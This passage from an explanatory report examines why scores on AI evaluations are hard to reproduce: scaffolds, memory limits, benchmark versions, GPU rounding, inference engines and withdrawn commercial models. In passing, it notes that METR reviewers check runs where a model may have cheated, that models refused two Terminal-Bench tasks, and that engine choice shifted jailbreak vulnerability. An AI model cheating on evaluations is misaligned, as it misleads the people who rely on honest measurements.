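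That was an error, but defensible choices also change the estimates. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered data showed strictly better performance, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit failures on easy tasks.

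METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and try other curves, but they cannot rerun the tasks that are private, which are about 85% of the total. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also examine runs in which a model may have cheated and decide whether to change the score. Another lab using Inspect would have different reviewers, who might make different decisions.

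### One scaffold for everyone, or the best for each

Two of the models METR tested seem to have been sensitive to the scaffold, so an evaluator has to decide which scaffold to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, says that a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but that evaluators need a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do.

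The choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Using one standard scaffold for every model removes this source of variation, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. An evaluator who tailors the scaffold to each model may instead keep adjusting it until the score on that particular test goes up.

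METR guards against this by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then running the model on a separate, larger set. This works well for estimating a model's limits, and it suits decisions about dangerous capabilities better than using a standard scaffold. But the result is harder to reproduce, because another team could follow the same procedure and settle on a different scaffold.

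### When more memory makes the test easier

Terminal-Bench gives agents engineering and data tasks to complete through a computer's command line. When Anthropic ran version 2.0 on its own machines, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. This happened because the two setups enforced memory limits differently. Anthropic's cluster killed a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allocation, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief overruns.

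Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings that differed only in resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The model scored six points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

Up to about three times the recommended amounts, extra resources mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents were now succeeding with methods that the limits had previously ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before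 the agent has written any of the solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can pass under either limit.

Anthropic recommends that each test specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the task is killed, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amounts. This is sensible, although scores within that range still varied by nearly two points, a difference that was not significant. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups match.

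The effect depends on the test. On 227 SWE-bench problems, giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction across several Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

### Repairs and version numbers

Fixing the memory alone would not have reproduced an old Terminal-Bench score. Version 2.1, released on 6 May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The developers had pinned each task's starting software, but agents could still download more from the internet, and in nine tasks something outside the test had changed since it was built. Eight tasks provided too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that contradicted the grading. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query but the tests checked for Spark SQL,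 a different dialect.

Most of the agent-model combinations the developers tried scored higher on the repaired version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Anyone who compared its new score with another model's old one could easily mistake the effect of the repairs for model progress.

Version 4.0 applied Anthropic's method of calibrating resources and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Terminal-Bench also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two that models refused to attempt. Its version numbers now tell users what to do with old results:

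- A change in the first number means they must run the test again, because the tasks, prompts, tools or resources have changed.
- A change in the second number means they can keep the agents' work but must grade it again.
- A change in the third number means the old scores still stand.

Under these rules, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number. The scheme improves on names that don't show such changes, but old scores can still carry over from a different environment. This happens when an outside dependency changes after the old run and someone then pins it, because pinning changes only the third number.

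### The noise underneath

Agent scores also vary between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for a single attempt at each problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led agents to different strategies.

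The six-point effect of memory on Terminal-Bench is as large as the widest range that Bjarnason and colleagues found from chance alone, though on a different test. The largest scaffold effects that Epoch AI reports are much larger. One run of each setup would be too few to detect an effect as small as the 1.54 points from extra memory on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran every problem ten times. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two setups is about 4.2 points after one run of each and 1.3 points after ten.

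## Repeating published results when the model or server has changed

When someone repeats a published result a year or two later, the hosting service may have new machines, the software libraries will have changed, and the company may have withdrawn the model. Open models allow the cleanest test of how much changes in hardware and software affect results, because their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same as long as somebody keeps a copy.

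### Three models on fourteen HELM tests

In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues reran three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen tests from HELM and compared the results with HELM's official records. They paired items only if the prompt and reference answer were identical, then counted how often the scores agreed. Comparing item by item reveals differences that an average doesn't show, since two runs can both score 60% and still disagree on many questions.

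The pairing worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and test. The three failures were all on Entity Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same thing. Both sides had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but none of the items matched. HELM samples rows from a table of product pairs using a fixed random seed, and a newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had ordered the rows differently. When Batzner and colleagues ran HELM with libraries from the original period, they got the official items. Matching the records by ID number would have meant comparing answers to different questions. Terminal-Bench had a similar problem with software that changed after its developers built the tasks.

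The largest disagreement among the paired items was Pythia's result on a test of reasoning from simple facts and rules. The official answers were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly above zero. HELM had sent those requests to a hosting company, Together AI, whereas Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves. Together AI's server had generated answers, but each began with a line break, and the recipe specified cutting the text off at the first line break. The official zero is therefore poor evidence about Pythia's reasoning. The public records showed that the answers were empty, but finding the cause required HELM's lower-level files and source code.

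On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Some disagreement is normal here because the recipe uses a temperature of 1. If a run has a chance $p$ of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 4% on every question, the expected agreement is 92%. A model with a higher average $p$ could also reach 92% if it nearly always got some questions right and others wrong. Chance can explain the result, as Batzner and colleagues conclude, but with some mix of easy and hard questions it could explain any agreement above 50%. The official records also kept one answer per question, while the rerun kept five. Comparing two new runs with each other would show more directly how much disagreement chance produces.

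Most of the remaining differences came from Pythia giving different answers to the same questions. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the copy of the model, its numerical precision or the software that ran it.

### What published scores leave out

The reruns were a trial of a larger project, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. Each record covers who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the generation settings and what the score means, and it can include every prompt and answer. If contributors don't know a setting, the record lists it as absent, with no default filled in. The database keeps conflicting results, so it has both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, each with the name of its harness. Once the project accepts a record, nobody edits it, and any correction is a new record linked to the old one.

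By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. In over 98% of rows, the field for the service that ran the model is blank or "unknown". This figure may overstate how often the information is missing, because about 71% of the rows come from one source, alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and the format has a separate field for models that evaluators run on their own machines. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, the service appeared in 27% of rows on average and the temperature in 23%. Some of the original papers may state these settings, but anyone who relies on the database usually cannot set up the same run.

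Rerunning everything would also be expensive. Batzner and colleagues assume 230,000 runs of 1,000 questions each, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question, and add 60% for a second model that grades the answers. At the prices of a mid-range commercial model, one run costs 96 cents and all of them cost about $221,000. A more expensive model raises the total to $368,000, and a very cheap one with no grader lowers it to about $4,000.

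Repeating the collection would really cost far more than the estimate, because twenty tokens is enough for a short answer but not for a chain of reasoning, and the estimate leaves out the extra cost of agents. In the same database, one agent run of Claude Opus 4.1 on a test called CORE-Bench Hard cost $412, the same as 400 of the assumed mid-priced runs.

### Why identical weights give different answers

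Even at temperature zero, the same weights and prompt often produce different text, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with BF16, a common 16-bit number format that has no values between 1 and about 1.0078:

- Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078.
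- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the batch size (the number of requests they process together).

These tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost tied, because at temperature zero the model always picks the more likely one. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. The two answers therefore began differently, and a reasoning model can go on to write thousands of tokens along a different line of thought.

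Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 30 competition maths problems of AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. This is the "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract, which is easy to misread as the gap between the best and worst set-ups, but that gap must have been larger. With 32-bit numbers, accuracy did not vary.

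The variation looks larger on AIME'24 because each question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. The two models that were not trained to reason at length had standard deviations below two points on AIME'24.

The wording of a model's outputs also changes much more often than its score. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. Many of those texts may still end in the same answer.

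Llama 3.2's chat template can cause differences unrelated to rounding, because it inserts the current date into the prompt and so changes the prompt after midnight. In tests that ran over two days, up to 37.6% of problems differed between GPUs for this reason alone. An evaluator who did not know about the date could easily have attributed the differences to the hardware.

### Machines, averages and vanished gains

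Averaging several runs does not always remove the differences between machines. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on five computing clusters and found that average accuracy on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Some of that difference is probably chance, because single runs of these models have a standard deviation of about 6 points. With that much variation, averages of ten runs on five identical clusters would typically span about 4 points, and would span more than 7 about one time in twenty. Only the 8-point spread is larger than chance would usually produce, and only slightly.

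Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models whose developers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The OpenRS developers had reported improvements of 10–15% on several maths tests. In the retest, the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model they started from. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored clearly higher, at 37.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute gains like those reported for OpenRS to unclear comparisons and unreported variance. They released their software in a container so that anyone can rent the same type of GPU and repeat the test.

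Full 32-bit calculation removes nearly all of the rounding differences but doubles the memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, uses less memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Cooper and colleagues instead fix the order of the additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text on different GPUs, and its final answer was the same.

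All of these methods require control of the server. When an evaluator sends questions to a company's servers, other customers' requests affect the batch size. Yuan and colleagues also give more practical advice, which is to run the test many times at a normal temperature and report the average with error bars. For the DeepSeek model on AIME'24, the standard deviation across set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Most evaluators need a score that others can reproduce, which doesn't require the text to match word for word.

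### The program that runs the model

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and does the calculations. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines against a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They used the same GPU and weights, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time so that batch size could not affect the results.

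On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on the Transformers engine and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. Each engine gave the same score in all 12 of its runs, so an evaluator who reran the test only on Ollama would have found the result perfectly reproducible.

Two Ollama behaviours, rather than rounding, were the main cause of this gap. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, even though Pape and colleagues had turned off its prompt formatting. By default it also penalised repetition, which discourages a model from reusing words and numbers it may need while working through a problem. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. These gains add up to more than the original gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

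Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected such settings. Many engines save time by reusing calculations from earlier prompts, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Turning off this reuse in Ollama raised the same model's score on GPQA by 3.5 points, or seven of 198 questions. No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

The 16.6-point gap was also the largest in Pape and colleagues' main comparison, although they found gaps of up to 17.2 points when they repeated the tests on another type of GPU. For Qwen3 30B on GSM8K, the best and worst engines were only 0.09 points apart. The models ranked in the same order as with Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, but this was a weak check because most of the models differed so much in ability. In safety testing, the choice of engine changed the DeepSeek model's vulnerability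 to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) by 8.9 points.

Published papers rarely report these details. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the inference engine.

### Repeating studies that used commercial models

Outsiders cannot choose the inference engine or inspect the weights of a commercial model. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat studies from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 85 articles they started with, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and only five of the 18 could be run. They partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced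 none.

They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and checked whether the published figure fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own results. These are some of the comparisons:

| Task and measure | Published | 95% range of the repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating Go code, success rate | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
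| Summarising PHP code, quality score | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 |
| Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Parsing Mac system logs, accuracy score | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 |

A published figure passes this check more easily when results vary more between repeats. The study of security flaws counts as partly reproduced, but the precision in the table ranged from 50% to 82% between repeats, so very different published figures would also have passed. The figure for Mac logs failed, although it was only about 0.02 from the typical repeat.

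The translation results are too far apart for noise to explain, but the cause is unclear. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot, which may differ from the one used originally. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. In the study of code summaries, a change of model may have reversed the conclusion. The study's special prompting method had beaten a simpler one, but it did worse on Python and PHP with the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Angermeir and colleagues used.

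Most of the failures had more ordinary causes. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight did not identify the model tested. Formal checks at the conferences did not prevent this, as about half of the articles with a badge certifying reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

### Dated snapshots and withdrawn models

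If the studies had named a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, nobody would have had to guess which version of GPT-4 they used. Angermeir and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise that for such a snapshot "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", but they could not test it because too few of the studies had specified one.

Even if OpenAI keeps a model snapshot unchanged, as it promises, the answers may not be identical. Yuan and colleagues got different answers from the same weights just by changing the hardware and batch size, and a snapshot's name doesn't specify either. Using a fixed snapshot should still make an average over many runs much easier to reproduce.

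That benefit ends when the company withdraws the snapshot. The study of code summaries used code-davinci-002 for most of its experiments, and by the time of the repeat only one of its three models was still available. Angermeir and colleagues list five of the 18 studies that had looked repeatable as affected by withdrawn models, though they write "at least four" in their text. METR also lost access to some of its older models this way. Testing a successor measures the newer model's performance but cannot confirm the old score.

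Open models don't have this problem. In 2026, Batzner and colleagues could still rerun Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon, which all date from 2023. Angermeir and colleagues therefore suggest testing an open model alongside the commercial one. About half of the 85 articles had not done this. Saving every prompt and answer also helps, because other people can regrade the old answers after the model is no longer available. They could find a fault like Pythia's empty answers, but they could not learn how the model would have responded to a corrected prompt.
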